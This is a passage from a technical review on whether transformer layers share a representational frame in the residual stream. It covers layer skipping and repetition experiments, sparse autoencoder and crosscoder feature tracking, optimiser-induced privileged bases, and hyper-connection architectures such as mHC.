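| 5 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| 17 | 0.41 | 1.65 |

The errors are relative to the length of the stream, and with 17 copies the error exceeds that length. Real copies would not write exactly the same vector each time, because their inputs change, but Sun and colleagues did find that the states drifted apart and that their variance grew sharply in the last two layers. When the team skipped the same layers instead, the states kept roughly the same pattern of similarities as in the unchanged model.

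### Stages of inference

Layers with different functions could still work in a different order if neighbouring layers contribute to the same stage of a task. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) propose four such stages in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. They deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The models retained 72 to 95 per cent of their original accuracy in predicting the next token, and changes to the first and last layers did the most damage.

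In the middle of the network, swapping two neighbouring layers did less harm than deleting one. This agrees with Sun and colleagues' results for longer blocks and Veit and colleagues' results from swapping blocks in residual image classifiers.

| Stage | What the layers do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine nearby tokens into words and names | Attention concentrates on the preceding tokens |
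| Feature engineering | Build features that depend on the context | A linear classifier gets better at telling which sense of a word the text uses |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn features into candidate next tokens | More neurons promote specific tokens, and the logit lens becomes more certain |
| Residual sharpening | Remove features and candidates no longer needed | Neurons that suppress specific tokens become most common |

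Lad and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, and the stages overlap. The neurons that promote tokens appear around the middle of the network and are most common at about 85 per cent of its depth. The classifier for word senses is most accurate near the middle, and its accuracy declines in later layers. The decline could mean that later layers erase the distinction between senses, or only that they store it in a less linear form.

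They describe the first layer as an extension of the embedding that converts token vectors into the basis of the residual stream. Strictly speaking, the layer cannot change the basis, but it can add features that all later layers need, which would be enough to explain why removing it is catastrophic.

### Replacing, exchanging and deleting layers in newer models

*No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) compares two ways of changing a model's layers, replacement and interchange, by measuring the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after each change. Replacement copies one layer's weights into another layer's position, so the overwritten layer's function is lost. Interchange swaps the two layers' positions, so both still run, but in a different order.

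In Llama-3.1-8B, interchange changed the predictions less than replacement for all 31 pairs of neighbouring layers, with a divergence on average 0.30 times as large. Even replacement had little effect on most pairs, with a divergence below 0.05 for 27 of them. This is consistent with the failure of middle repeat, because one copy of a neighbour is a much smaller change than many copies of a distant layer. But a low divergence could mean either that two neighbours have similar functions or that neither adds much to the residual stream.

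In Qwen3-8B, the replacement divergence was never below 0.10, yet Garcia could delete some layers with little increase in perplexity. So, as in Llama-2, replacing a layer with another can do more harm than deleting it. The table gives the smallest increase in perplexity Garcia found across several methods for choosing which layers to delete.

| Layers deleted | Qwen3-8B (36 layers) | Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) |
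|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 9.2% |
| 3 | 10.2% | 28.3% |
| 5 | 45.4% | 57.2% |

The damage depends heavily on which layers are deleted. In Qwen3-8B, deleting layer 17 raised perplexity by the 2.5 per cent shown in the table, while deleting layer 6 raised it by 73.9 per cent. In Llama-3.1-8B, deleting layers 2, 3 and 5 raised it by 489.5 per cent. Garcia's preprint has a single author, but its finding that early layers are fragile agrees with the earlier studies.

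Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues removed up to half the layers of some models and briefly fine-tuned what remained, with little loss on question answering. This shows that the models didn't need all their layers for these questions. It is weaker evidence that the original layers shared directions, because fine-tuning let the remaining layers adapt to their new inputs.

To measure directly how much layers depend on each other, Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer of Llama 3.1 70B at a time and recorded how much this changed what every later layer wrote. Skipping a layer in the first half often changed the later writes considerably. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less, although the second-half layers mattered about as much for predicting the current token as the first-half ones. The late layers therefore seem to contribute mostly independently of each other, like A and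 B in the toy example when both read the first axis.

When Csordás and colleagues skipped a late layer only at earlier token positions, the predictions for later tokens hardly changed. They conclude that the second half of the network mostly refines the current prediction and computes little that other positions reuse. The measurements come from only ten maths problems, but they suggest why late layers might tolerate reordering without being interchangeable.

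### Repeating a group of layers

Middle repeat runs one layer many times in place of others. A less disruptive test keeps every layer and runs a group of them twice. On the second run, the group's first layer receives the last layer's output, which comes from several layers later than its usual input. If the model still works, the first layer can use that later state.

dnhkng (2026), in *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs*, reports that duplicating seven middle layers of Qwen2-72B, with no change to the weights, improved its scores on every benchmark of a public leaderboard. Duplicating a single layer did nothing, and duplicating too many made the model worse. The post interprets this as a sign that training produces circuits of about seven layers that work only as a whole.

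Later tests make such a fixed size doubtful. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, found that simply repeating a group usually lowered performance. They got better results by shortening each step. If g(x) is the state after one pass through the group, they repeat

x ← x + (g(x) − x) / K

for K rounds, so the total write stays close to that of a single pass. A plain repetition adds roughly K times as much, and the later layers never received such states in training. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, two shortened rounds had these effects on the average accuracy over 16 tasks:

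| Repeated layers | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 14 | +0.18 |
| 13–14 | +0.06 |
| 13–15 | +0.21 |
| 12–15 | +0.55 |
| 11–16 | −0.82 |
| 8–19 | −0.63 |
| All 28 | −27.73 |

The gains are small. The largest reported on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark, was 2.64 points, for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Shortening the steps also makes this an easier test of shared directions, because it keeps the states closer to normal. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) also reports modest gains from repeating a group of layers in frozen models. Even small gains are some evidence for shared directions, since a layer that could not read the returned state should make the results worse. The large loss from repeating the whole network shows that this compatibility does not extend to the ends, where the first layers would have to read a state prepared for the output.

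In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) mapped this tolerance in Qwen3-8B by skipping or repeating every group of neighbouring layers. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro collapsed when they skipped or repeated groups that crossed layer 6. Repeating layers 18 to 22 improved accuracy, without shortening the steps. The groups that the model tolerated also matched the layers that gave similar predictions under a decoder.

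Westerhoff and colleagues then searched for a separate combination of skips and repeats for each question in six models. Many questions that a model normally got wrong had some combination that produced the right answer. But the search had access to the right answers and could try many combinations, so some successes may be lucky guesses. Undoing one change usually made the answer wrong again, and on MMLU-Pro the combinations depended on the position of the right option rather than its content. When they trained a small network to choose a combination from the question alone, it ranked the normal order first for every model. The search shows that models often still work when their layers are rearranged, but it is poor evidence that the rearranged layers reason better.

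### Does the middle region persist in larger and newer models?

When Sun and colleagues skipped the same fraction of layers in Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, performance fell by nearly the same amount. Mistral-7B behaved much like Llama-2-7B, while Pythia-6.9B was less tolerant, especially of changes in layer order. Across Pythia sizes, only one layer stood out at the end, and the beginning took up a smaller share of the layers in larger models. A tolerant middle region is therefore common, but its boundaries and degree of tolerance depend on the model.

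Csordás and colleagues fitted linear maps between the states of Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 14B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the larger model appears to spread similar work over more layers. Its middle region would then be longer but wouldn't have a new kind of structure.

In the newer Qwen3-8B, Westerhoff and colleagues' accuracy tests and Garcia's deletions both show the early boundary at layer 6. The late boundary depends more on the test. Skipping groups of layers after layer 25 had little effect on multiple-choice accuracy in Westerhoff and colleagues' tests, but deleting layers 28, 31 and 32 raised perplexity by 48.1 per cent in Garcia's. Multiple-choice accuracy depends only on which option the model ranks highest, whereas perplexity depends on the exact probability of every token. If late layers mainly refine these probabilities, as Csordás and colleagues propose, removing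 them can raise perplexity considerably with little effect on accuracy.

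## Do features and coordinates keep their roles from layer to layer?

The experiments with rearranged layers test whole states. If a layer still works after being moved, many of the features it uses must lie along the directions it learned in training, but a benchmark score doesn't show which features these are or for how many layers each one keeps its direction. To follow a single feature, researchers first need a list of the features in each layer. They usually get one from a sparse autoencoder, the kind of auxiliary network McCann used to compare separate training runs.

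A sparse autoencoder turns a state h into a much longer vector z, then rebuilds the state from it:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The autoencoder's training loss penalises errors in ĥ and nonzero entries in z, so the autoencoder learns to describe each state with only a few entries. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the residual stream, and the matching entry of z gives its strength. The columns form a dictionary of features. Gemma 2 2B, a language model with 26 layers and a hidden size of 2,304, has a public set of autoencoders with 16,384 directions per layer. In most layers, about 70 to 80 of these directions are active at a typical token. Researchers name a direction after the texts that activate it most. For example, one direction in layer 3 responds to terms related to gravity.

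### Pairing the features of neighbouring layers

Autoencoders trained on different layers list their features in unrelated orders. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, therefore searched for the one-to-one pairing that brings the weights of paired features closest together, without using any text. Comparing directions this way makes sense only because the residual stream gives both layers the same axes.

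They also had to correct for the growing norm of the residual stream. In these autoencoders, a feature counts as active only above a learned threshold, and the thresholds rise with depth as the norm grows. Multiplying each dictionary direction by its threshold before searching for pairs gave better matches.

Balagansky and colleagues checked the pairs in Gemma 2 by asking another language model whether the descriptions of the two features meant the same thing. For features from layers 10, 12 and 20, the similarity of meaning fell gradually with distance but remained substantial for about five layers. Before layer 10, almost no pairs had the same meaning.

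The poor matches in early layers may be due more to the autoencoders than to the model. In the first five layers, the average number of active features per token varies between 59 and 141 from one autoencoder to the next. When Balagansky and colleagues chose autoencoders with more similar averages, the matched pairs predicted the next layer's state better.

They also used the pairs to skip a layer. They encoded a state with its own dictionary, replaced each feature with its partner from the next layer and decoded the result with the next layer's dictionary. From layer 10 onwards, the model lost little accuracy in predicting text. But encoding and decoding the same state with its own dictionary worked about as well in those layers. The test therefore shows that the paired directions are nearly interchangeable, but it doesn't show that the pairing captures anything the skipped layer does.

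In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted how many features have a match in the next layer with a cosine similarity of at least 0.3. They also compared the 50 main directions of neighbouring dictionaries, using a score that is 1 if the two sets span the same subspace and 0 if their subspaces are perpendicular.

| | Layer 0 to 1 | Layer 1 to 2 | Later layers |
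|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, features with a match | 13% | 84% | 60–70% |
| GPT-2 small, subspace score | 0.26 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 2 2B, features with a match | 17% | 48% | Over 95% |
| Gemma 2 2B, subspace score | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.51 |

Both measures show a sharp break after layer 0. Two random subspaces of this size would score about 0.22 in GPT-2 and 0.12 in Gemma, so the main directions of GPT-2's first two dictionaries are almost unrelated. This fits Lad and colleagues' finding that removing the first layer does a lot of damage.

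In later layers the measures disagree, since Gemma has more matched features than GPT-2 but a much lower subspace score. The subspace score depends on which directions are most common in a dictionary. Like the principal components in SliceGPT, the most common directions can change even if every feature keeps its direction. The match count is lenient, because two directions with a cosine of 0.3 are still 73 degrees apart. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) shows that low-scoring pairs from neighbouring layers can have little in common. At a similarity of 0.31, a feature for the basketball player Carmelo Anthony is paired with one for geographical locations. At 0.46, the pair is "cantonment" and "Cantonese", which are similar only in spelling. That paper's scale may differ from a plain cosine, but a match at 0.3 needs further checking.

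### Where new features appear

In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) checked matches against the features' activity on real text. For each active feature in a state of Gemma 2 2B, they found the closest direction in the previous state, in the attention output and in the MLP output, then checked which of these were also active. If only the match in the previous state was active, the feature was probably already there. If only the match in the MLP output was active, the MLP had probably just created the feature.

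Up to about layer 5, many features had no active predecessor. The pattern was fairly steady from layer 6 to layer 15. The MLPs produced the most new features around layer 18, and after that most features came from the previous state. Late layers therefore seem to carry existing features forward more than they create new ones.

A high cosine alone would not have established this. McCann's dictionaries matched closely even across copies of Pythia with unrelated frames, perhaps because the autoencoders started from the same random weights. Laptev and colleagues also removed the predecessor from the state or from the block's output and checked whether the later feature disappeared. Removing the closest match worked much better than removing a random one of the five closest, so the cosine helps identify the direction a feature depends on. Predecessors in the residual stream had the strongest effect.

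Because matches between distant layers were harder to find, Laptev and colleagues linked neighbouring layers and joined the links into chains. But the directions at the two ends of a chain can have little in common. If each step turns a feature by 15 degrees in the same direction, the cosine between neighbours is 0.97, but after six steps the feature is perpendicular to where it started.

### One dictionary for every layer

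Training a single autoencoder on the states of all layers avoids the matching problem, because each feature has only one direction. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues did this in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024), mainly for Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They expected a feature to become active at some layer and stay active in the layers above.

Over 10 million tokens, most features were active at several layers, but for a single token a feature was often active at only one. If a feature is active at layer 4 for half of the tokens and at layer 8 for the other half, the variance of its layer number is 4 over all tokens but 0 for any one token. In the Pythia models, the variance for a single token was only about 1 to 10 per cent of the same feature's variance over all tokens.

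So the features persisted much less than expected. A change of direction could explain this, but so could the design of the autoencoder. It rescales each state, then keeps only the 32 strongest features. An unchanged feature becomes relatively smaller as later blocks add to the stream, so it may drop out of the top 32. Lawson and colleagues name both drift and the growing size of the layers' changes as possible reasons.

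To test whether features seemed to vanish only because each layer used a different rotation, they translated each state with the tuned lens before encoding it. If rotation were the cause, this should have kept features active across more layers. It did so slightly for single tokens, but over many tokens the features became less spread out across layers. Rotation is therefore probably not the main reason features seem to vanish, although the tuned lens corrects only what matters for predicting the next token.

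The experiment also can't show that a direction means the same thing wherever it is active. If one block clears the direction that encoded "plural" and a later block uses it to encode "French", a single dictionary might have one feature for both.

### A separate direction at every layer

A crosscoder drops the requirement that a feature keep its direction. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, trained one on an 18-layer language model. It computes a single list of feature strengths f from the states of all layers, then rebuilds each state with a dictionary of its own:

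f = ReLU(Σₗ W_enc,ₗ hₗ + b)

ĥₗ = W_dec,ₗ f + bₗ

For a given input, a feature has the same strength at every layer, but the direction and length of its vector can differ between the layers' dictionaries. The vector can shrink to zero at a layer where the feature is not represented.

Most features' vectors were longest at one layer and got shorter, often gradually, in the layers before and after it. Many were still sizeable in most or all layers. Lindsey and colleagues also trained versions in which each feature could cover only a limited number of neighbouring layers. Accuracy improved steadily as they raised this limit and did not suddenly level off at any point, so features do not seem to span a typical number of layers.

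The directions were much more stable than chance but drifted considerably, even at layers where the feature was strong. Some directions turned as their features faded, some stayed almost fixed, and some changed quickly even though their features lasted through the whole model. The note presents these results as preliminary, and most of the evidence is plots of sampled features.

Another crosscoder compared the residual stream before an MLP with the MLP's output. Some features existed only before the MLP, some only in its output, and some in both. The shared features had somewhat similar directions in the two places, but the similarity was low and varied a lot. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that MLPs pass on many features with the same meaning but in a different direction.

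The features may still keep their old directions, because the comparison uses the MLP's output before the residual connection adds it to the stream. If "plural" lies along (1, 0) and the MLP writes (0, 1) in response, the crosscoder shows a turn of 90 degrees, even though the original (1, 0) is still in the stream. Much of the measured drift could therefore come from copies of features added in new directions.

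### Can the dictionaries themselves create drift?

The methods disagree partly because they define a persistent feature differently. Suppose "plural" lies along (1, 0) after layer 5, along (0.71, 0.71) after layer 6 and along (0, 1) after layer 7.

| Method | What it would find |
|---|---|
| Pairing neighbouring layers | One chain with a cosine of 0.71 at each step |
| Pairing layers 5 and 7 directly | No match |
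| One dictionary for all layers | Probably two or more short-lived features |
| Crosscoder | One lasting feature with three directions |

A dictionary can also split or merge features when the model's representation has not changed. Suppose two layers both represent "dog" along (1, 0) and "cat" along (0, 1). The first layer's autoencoder learns both directions, but the second learns a single feature "pet" along (0.71, 0.71) because this uses one entry instead of two. The best cosine for each animal is then only 0.71. A one-to-one pairing makes the error worse, because either "dog" or "cat" must be matched with an unrelated feature. Laptev and colleagues avoid this forced mismatch by letting several features share a match.

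Balagansky and colleagues' results for early layers show that the objection matters in practice, since the choice of autoencoder alone affected how well the layers matched. Cho and colleagues found a related problem with features that respond to a single word and its variants. In 178 of 208 tests, each covering one layer of one model, deleting such features significantly lowered the word's score. But in one family of autoencoders, the word almost always regained roughly its old rank. Results differed more between families than between model sizes within a family. These tests measured the effect of deleting features rather than the features' directions, but an autoencoder that changes a feature's apparent role could also change how many layers it appears to last.

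We could measure how much mismatch comes from the dictionaries themselves by training two autoencoders on the same layer and pairing their features. A mismatch between two different layers would be evidence of drift only if it were larger than this.

Crosscoders avoid separate dictionaries but have the opposite weakness, because they treat two features as one if both are active on the same inputs. Suppose an early layer represents "the current word is Barack" and a late layer represents "the next word is Obama". If the two nearly always occur together, a crosscoder may combine them into a single feature whose direction changes quickly from layer to layer. Some of the fast-turning features in the 18-layer model might therefore be two features, one causing the other, rather than a single feature that changed direction.

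Newer methods build the links between layers into the analysis. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) starts at the output and works backwards, training the features of each layer to predict those of the next. This could reduce accidental differences between dictionaries. But because the training selects features that predict each other, they are poor independent evidence that the model itself keeps the same representation from layer to layer. *CircuitSteer* (2026) links two features only if they are active on the same inputs and their directions have a high cosine similarity. This excludes many false matches, but it also misses features whose direction changes substantially between layers.

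### Steering at several layers

Researchers can make a model talk more or less about a topic by adding a feature's direction to the residual stream or removing it. Laptev and colleagues tried to suppress scientific topics after the prompt "I think that the biggest problem of contemporary theoretical physics is". They started with ten features from layers 3 to 24 and added related features from the chains. To rate the results, they multiplied a score for the topic's absence by a score for the text's coherence. Reducing the features at several layers scored higher than changing only the initial set. When they strengthened a topic instead, intervening at many layers had a larger effect but sometimes made the text less coherent.

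This supports the links between the features, but it does not test whether one direction works at every layer, because each layer receives its own version of the feature. To test that, we would have to take a steering vector from one layer and add it unchanged at another.

Such a test would need to account for the growth of the residual stream, since a transferred vector may seem to fail at a late layer only because it is too short. Success near the output would also be ambiguous, since the vector might raise the scores of certain words directly, without any later block using it. The most convincing result would be a rescaled vector that changes the same later features as the receiving layer's own vector.

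### Coordinates with extreme values

Tim Dettmers found that in large Transformers a few coordinates have values up to 20 times as large as any other. The same coordinates can stand out at many depths. In Pythia 12B, for example, two coordinates dominate the covariance from layer 4 on. We would not expect this from rotation alone. Features are directions, and because the whole stream can be rotated, they have no reason to lie along single coordinates. A typical feature should then be spread over all d coordinates, with about 1/√d of its length on each.

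In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the cause in a language model with about 200 million parameters and a hidden size of 1,280. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates (about 2 to 5 per cent) exceeded 6 in absolute value at some point, far above the normal range.

They also used a measure that needs no threshold, the kurtosis of a token's 1,280 coordinates. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. It is 3 for a normal distribution and higher if a few values are extreme. For example, 1,279 values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, plus a single value of 20, have a kurtosis of about 74.

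A random rotation spreads every feature over all the coordinates, so it should bring the kurtosis back to 3. In the trained model the kurtosis was far above 3, and after a random rotation it was almost exactly 3. The model's own axes are therefore special. (The reverse doesn't hold, as Elhage and colleagues point out, since a kurtosis of 3 does not prove that no axis is special.)

Outliers can make two layers look more similar than they are. The vectors (20, 1, 0) and (20, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.998, although only their first coordinates match. Subtracting the average over many inputs solves this if the large value is constant, but not if it varies from token to token.

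### Why would training favour some axes?

LayerNorm was an obvious possible cause of the extreme values, because it subtracts the average of the coordinates and gives each one its own gain. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version of RMSNorm that has a single gain for all coordinates and so works the same way after any rotation. The model performed just as well, and the extreme values were at least as pronounced as with LayerNorm.

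Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein suggested another explanation, limited numerical precision. Computers lose digits when they add a very large and a very small number, so it might help to keep large and small features on separate coordinates. To test this, Elhage and colleagues rotated the stream of the trained RMSNorm model and adjusted all its matrices to match. The loss changed by a tiny fraction of its value of about 3.02, and by much less than it varies between training runs with different random starts.

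Precision might still matter during training, so they trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the weights. One model used the same rotation for every read and write, and the other used a different rotation for each. The learned matrices could compensate for these rotations, so both models could represent the same functions as an ordinary Transformer. Both learned about equally well.

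| Model | Coordinates of the stream | Coordinates in which the layers compute |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Extreme values | The same coordinates |
| Same rotation everywhere | Kurtosis about 3 | Extreme values, much as in the normal model |
| Different rotations | Kurtosis about 3 | Only slightly more extreme than normal, mostly in early layers |

In the model with one shared rotation, the extreme values appear along the axes of the weights, not those of the stream. Elhage and colleagues take this as strong evidence against the precision hypothesis.

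Their remaining explanation was the optimiser, Adam. It divides each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradients, so its steps depend on the choice of axes. If the first gradient for two weights is (3, 1), ordinary gradient descent moves three times as far along the first axis as along the second, while Adam's first step is the same length along both. If we rotated the axes so that the whole gradient lay along one of them, Adam would move along the gradient. Their conclusion about Adam is provisional, because they ruled out the other explanations but did not train a model without it.

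Caples and Neuhaus made this comparison in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, a LessWrong post. They reproduced the outliers in a 12-million-parameter language model trained on simple children's stories. When they replaced Adam with stochastic gradient descent, which does not scale each weight separately, the special axes disappeared. This is the most direct evidence that Adam is the cause, although it comes from very small models. It is more convincing if the two models reached a similar loss, since a model that has learned less might not have developed outliers yet. Newer optimisers such as Muon, which treat a weight matrix as a whole, offer a further test. If Adam's scaling is responsible, models trained with them should have weaker outliers, except perhaps where Adam still updates part of the model, such as the token table.

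### Why the same axis can stand out at every layer

Adam can favour the axes of a single weight matrix, but this makes one axis stand out along the whole residual stream only if the matrices share their axes. The residual connection makes them do so, because it adds coordinate 17 of every block's output to coordinate 17 of the stream. A small preference for that coordinate in many blocks can then build up. If 36 blocks each write a value of 1 to it, the total is 36. If each block instead wrote a vector of length 1 in its own random direction, the sum would have a length of about 6, or about 0.17 per coordinate when spread over 1,280 coordinates.

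The model with different rotations is a test of this. Its blocks still share one stream and can use each other's features, but Adam's preferred axes point in a different direction for each matrix, and the extreme values almost vanish. Elhage and colleagues describe the layers of a normal model as "colluding" to create these values. The model with different rotations learned as well as the others, so the blocks evidently need a common stream but not common axes for their weights.

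The outliers are therefore a limited exception to the expectation that individual axes mean nothing. A coordinate that is large at every depth has a recognisable numerical role, but it may not represent the same fact at every depth, or any fact at all. Most other coordinates show no comparable sign of a fixed role.

### Privilege that depends on the prediction

Some directions might be special because of what the model computes, rather than because of the optimiser. Guda argues for this in a 2026 preprint and an accompanying LessWrong post. For each prompt, he takes the output vector of the predicted token, such as "Paris", and removes that direction from the state. He then sorts what remains by how much it varies between prompts.

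He reports that the prediction direction is 84 to 87 degrees from the main directions of variation. Two random directions in a space with 4,096 dimensions are typically about 89 degrees apart, so the near-right angle he finds striking is slightly smaller than expected by chance.

Guda also scrambled different parts of the state at about 70 per cent of the model's depth, at every step of generating a text. Scrambling the most variable directions changed the output after 1.17 tokens on average, compared with about 23 tokens for a random subspace. This shows that those directions matter, but it is weaker evidence that their relation to the prediction makes them special, because scrambling them presumably also changes the state more than scrambling random ones. Separating these two explanations would require a control that changes the state by the same amount.

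Even if other researchers replicate the result, it would not imply that individual coordinates have a meaning, because the prediction direction differs from prompt to prompt and rotating the whole stream also rotates the output vectors. "Privilege" here means a special role in the computation, whereas Elhage and colleagues use the word for special axes.

Guda rotated the content of the most variable directions only once, at an early layer, leaving it more than 90 degrees from its original orientation. In the models without separate expert subnetworks, it was back to within about a degree of that orientation by the second-to-last layer. The residual connection alone would have carried the rotated content forward, so later blocks must have rebuilt much of the original from information elsewhere in the network. If so, a feature may keep its direction partly because blocks restore it, and not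 only because the residual connection carries it forward unchanged.

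## Do other architectures and training objectives loosen or strengthen the tie?

A residual connection ties the frames of the states together because the old state enters the sum without passing through any weights. Some newer architectures put weights on this path, and whether that loosens the tie depends on the kind of weight. A single number can only lengthen, shorten or reverse a vector, so it cannot compensate for most rotations, but a d × d matrix can, as the extra matrices in SliceGPT did. Other designs reuse the same blocks or train the layers to agree.

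### Several streams in parallel

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*, replace the residual stream with n parallel streams, usually four. The model starts with n copies of each token's vector and adds the streams together at the end. If X is a table with one stream per row, each block updates it as follows:

X′ = BX + C · F(AX)

F is an ordinary attention or MLP computation. The n numbers in A set how much each stream contributes to the block's input, and those in C set how much of the block's output each stream receives. B is an n × n matrix that mixes the old streams. With one stream and all weights equal to 1, this is the usual residual connection, x + F(x).

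Every weight multiplies a whole vector, so each coordinate of one stream can mix only with the same coordinate of another. With two streams, if the first row of B is (0.9, 0.1), the first stream keeps 0.9 times its old content and receives 0.1 times the second stream's. The parameter count also shows how limited these weights are. In a 16-layer model with d = 2,048 and four streams, the simplest version adds 768 parameters, while a full matrix on the skip path of each of the 32 blocks would add about 134 million.

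The streams therefore need a common frame. Suppose two streams both represent "plural" as (1, 0) and "French" as (0, 1). A block that reads half of each stream receives (1, 0) for "plural", as it should. If the second stream's code were rotated by a quarter turn, that stream would hold "plural" as (0, 1), and the block would receive (0.5, 0.5), a mixture of "plural" and "French". With only one weight per stream, the block could read every feature correctly only by ignoring one of the streams. A stream could keep a separate frame only if no block combined it with the others or wrote to both.

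In the dynamic version, the network computes new weights for each token from the current streams. The matrices that compute these weights are additional read matrices, so they can absorb a rotation that all the streams share.

Hyper-connections loosen the rule that the old state has a weight of 1. Training can lower this weight, even to 0, which removes old content without any block writing its negative. Zhu and colleagues traced the contributions in a 1-billion-parameter model and found that the token's original vector reached the inputs of most layers but was missing from the final state. If it had remained there, it would have favoured repeating the current token, as in GPT-2.

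The inputs of adjacent layers also had a lower cosine similarity than in the ordinary model, but the layers may still use the same code. If one layer reads mostly from the first stream and the next mostly from the second, their inputs can differ greatly even if every direction means the same thing in both streams.

### DeepSeek's constrained version

The mixing matrices of successive blocks multiply, and their product can grow very large. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, report that in a 27-billion-parameter model the product amplified signals up to about 3,000-fold, and that the loss suddenly rose after roughly 12,000 training steps. Their solution, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), requires each mixing matrix B to be doubly stochastic, meaning it has no negative entries and every row and column sums to 1. The network makes the entries of an unconstrained matrix positive,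 then rescales its columns and rows in turn 20 times, which brings the sums close to 1. *mHC-lite* (Yang and Gao, 2026) instead builds B as a weighted average of permutation matrices, so the sums are exactly 1.

This constraint brings back an identity path. Let s be the sum of all the streams and c the sum of the write weights. Since each column of B sums to 1, mixing does not change the total, and we get

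s′ = s + c · F(AX).

The sum of the streams thus behaves like an ordinary residual stream. Mixing can redistribute a feature among the streams, but only a block's write can remove it from the sum or change its direction there. Because B has no negative entries, mixing also can't reverse a feature's sign. The tie is therefore stronger in mHC than in unconstrained hyper-connections.

But mixing also makes the streams more alike. If B has the rows (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75), and "plural" has a strength of 4 in one stream and 0 in the other, the strengths become 3 and 1 after one round of mixing, and 2.5 and 1.5 after two. The total stays at 4, but the difference halves each round. *cmHC* (2026) describes a trade-off in which too little mixing leaves the model with several separate single streams, and too much makes the streams almost indistinguishable.

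*oHC* (2026) uses 4 × 4 orthogonal matrices for B. These rotate the list of streams, so they differ from the rotations that the frame argument rules out. For example, a quarter turn of two streams puts the first stream's vector in the second and the negative of the second stream's vector in the first. "Plural" may change streams or sign, but it stays on the "plural" axis.

DeepSeek has adopted mHC in its large models. According to the company's own report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4-Pro (1.6 trillion parameters) and V4-Flash (284 billion) both use four streams. Each stream in V4-Pro has a hidden size of 7,168, so a matrix over the hidden dimension would have about 51 million entries, whereas a matrix that mixes the streams has 16. The frame argument therefore still applies to these models, but to four vectors per token position at every depth instead of one.

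### Weighted sums of earlier outputs

Zhu and colleagues show that hyper-connections are equivalent to giving each layer a weighted sum of everything the network computed before:

input of layer k = Σⱼ cₖⱼ · output of layer j,

where j runs from 0 (the token's first vector) to k − 1, and each cₖⱼ is a single number. *Depth Memory* (2026) likewise describes hyper-connections as an implicit way of mixing over depth. Attention Residuals belong to a family of designs that use such a sum directly. As long as every weight is a single number, the frame argument extends to all of them.

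The weights determine which outputs must share a frame. Two outputs need a common frame if some layer adds them, and this requirement is transitive. If layer 3 adds outputs 1 and 2, and layer 4 adds outputs 2 and 3, then outputs 1 and 3 must also share a frame, even if no layer adds them. In a plain network, each layer receives only the latest output, so no layer adds outputs together and there is no tie.

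An ordinary pre-norm Transformer adds each block's output to the residual stream with a weight of 1. The older post-norm layout normalises the stream after each addition, so the weight of early outputs shrinks with every block. If each block adds a perpendicular vector as long as the stream, each normalisation multiplies the old content by 1/√2, leaving about 3 per cent of its original strength after ten blocks. Neighbouring states still need a common frame because the network adds them, but a distant layer receives too little of an early feature to rely on it.

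The learned hyper-connection weights combine the two patterns. Most layers took their input mainly from a few layers just before them, but many also used the outputs of some of the lowest layers. In some places an attention layer contributed little to the MLP that followed it, so the two could almost have run in parallel. This resembles the parallel test on Llama-2, except that the network learned the arrangement during training.

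Weighted sums could also help features keep their directions. In an ordinary residual stream, a block that deletes a feature deletes it for every later block. With weighted sums, a late layer can give an early layer's output a large weight and ignore the layers in between, including any that wrote the negative of that output. The early and late layers can then use the same direction for a feature even if other layers no longer use the feature.

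| What carries the old content forward | What the weights multiply | Can each state have its own frame? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary residual connection | No weights | No |
| Hyper-connections, mHC and oHC | Whole streams | No |
| Weighted sum over earlier outputs | Whole outputs | No, if layers add several outputs |
| A learned d × d matrix at every block | Individual coordinates | Yes |

*Muon as a Residual Connection* (Huang, 2026) remarks that any orthogonal matrix R could replace the identity as the skip connection. If R is fixed, the representations at different layers would still be tied, even though the direction encoding a feature changes. For example, if R is a 90-degree rotation and "plural" starts along (1, 0), it lies along (0, 1) after one block and (−1, 0) after two, even if no block modifies it. The cosine similarity between its directions in adjacent layers is zero, which would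 suggest unrelated codes, but applying the inverse of R recovers the earlier direction. Only a learned matrix at each block would remove the tie.

### When one stream takes over

A shared frame doesn't ensure that the computation is spread across the streams. *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* (Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov, 2026) studied this in small language models with four streams, using the mHC-lite variant. The medium model has 12 layers and about 120 million parameters, and the large one has 24 layers and about 360 million.

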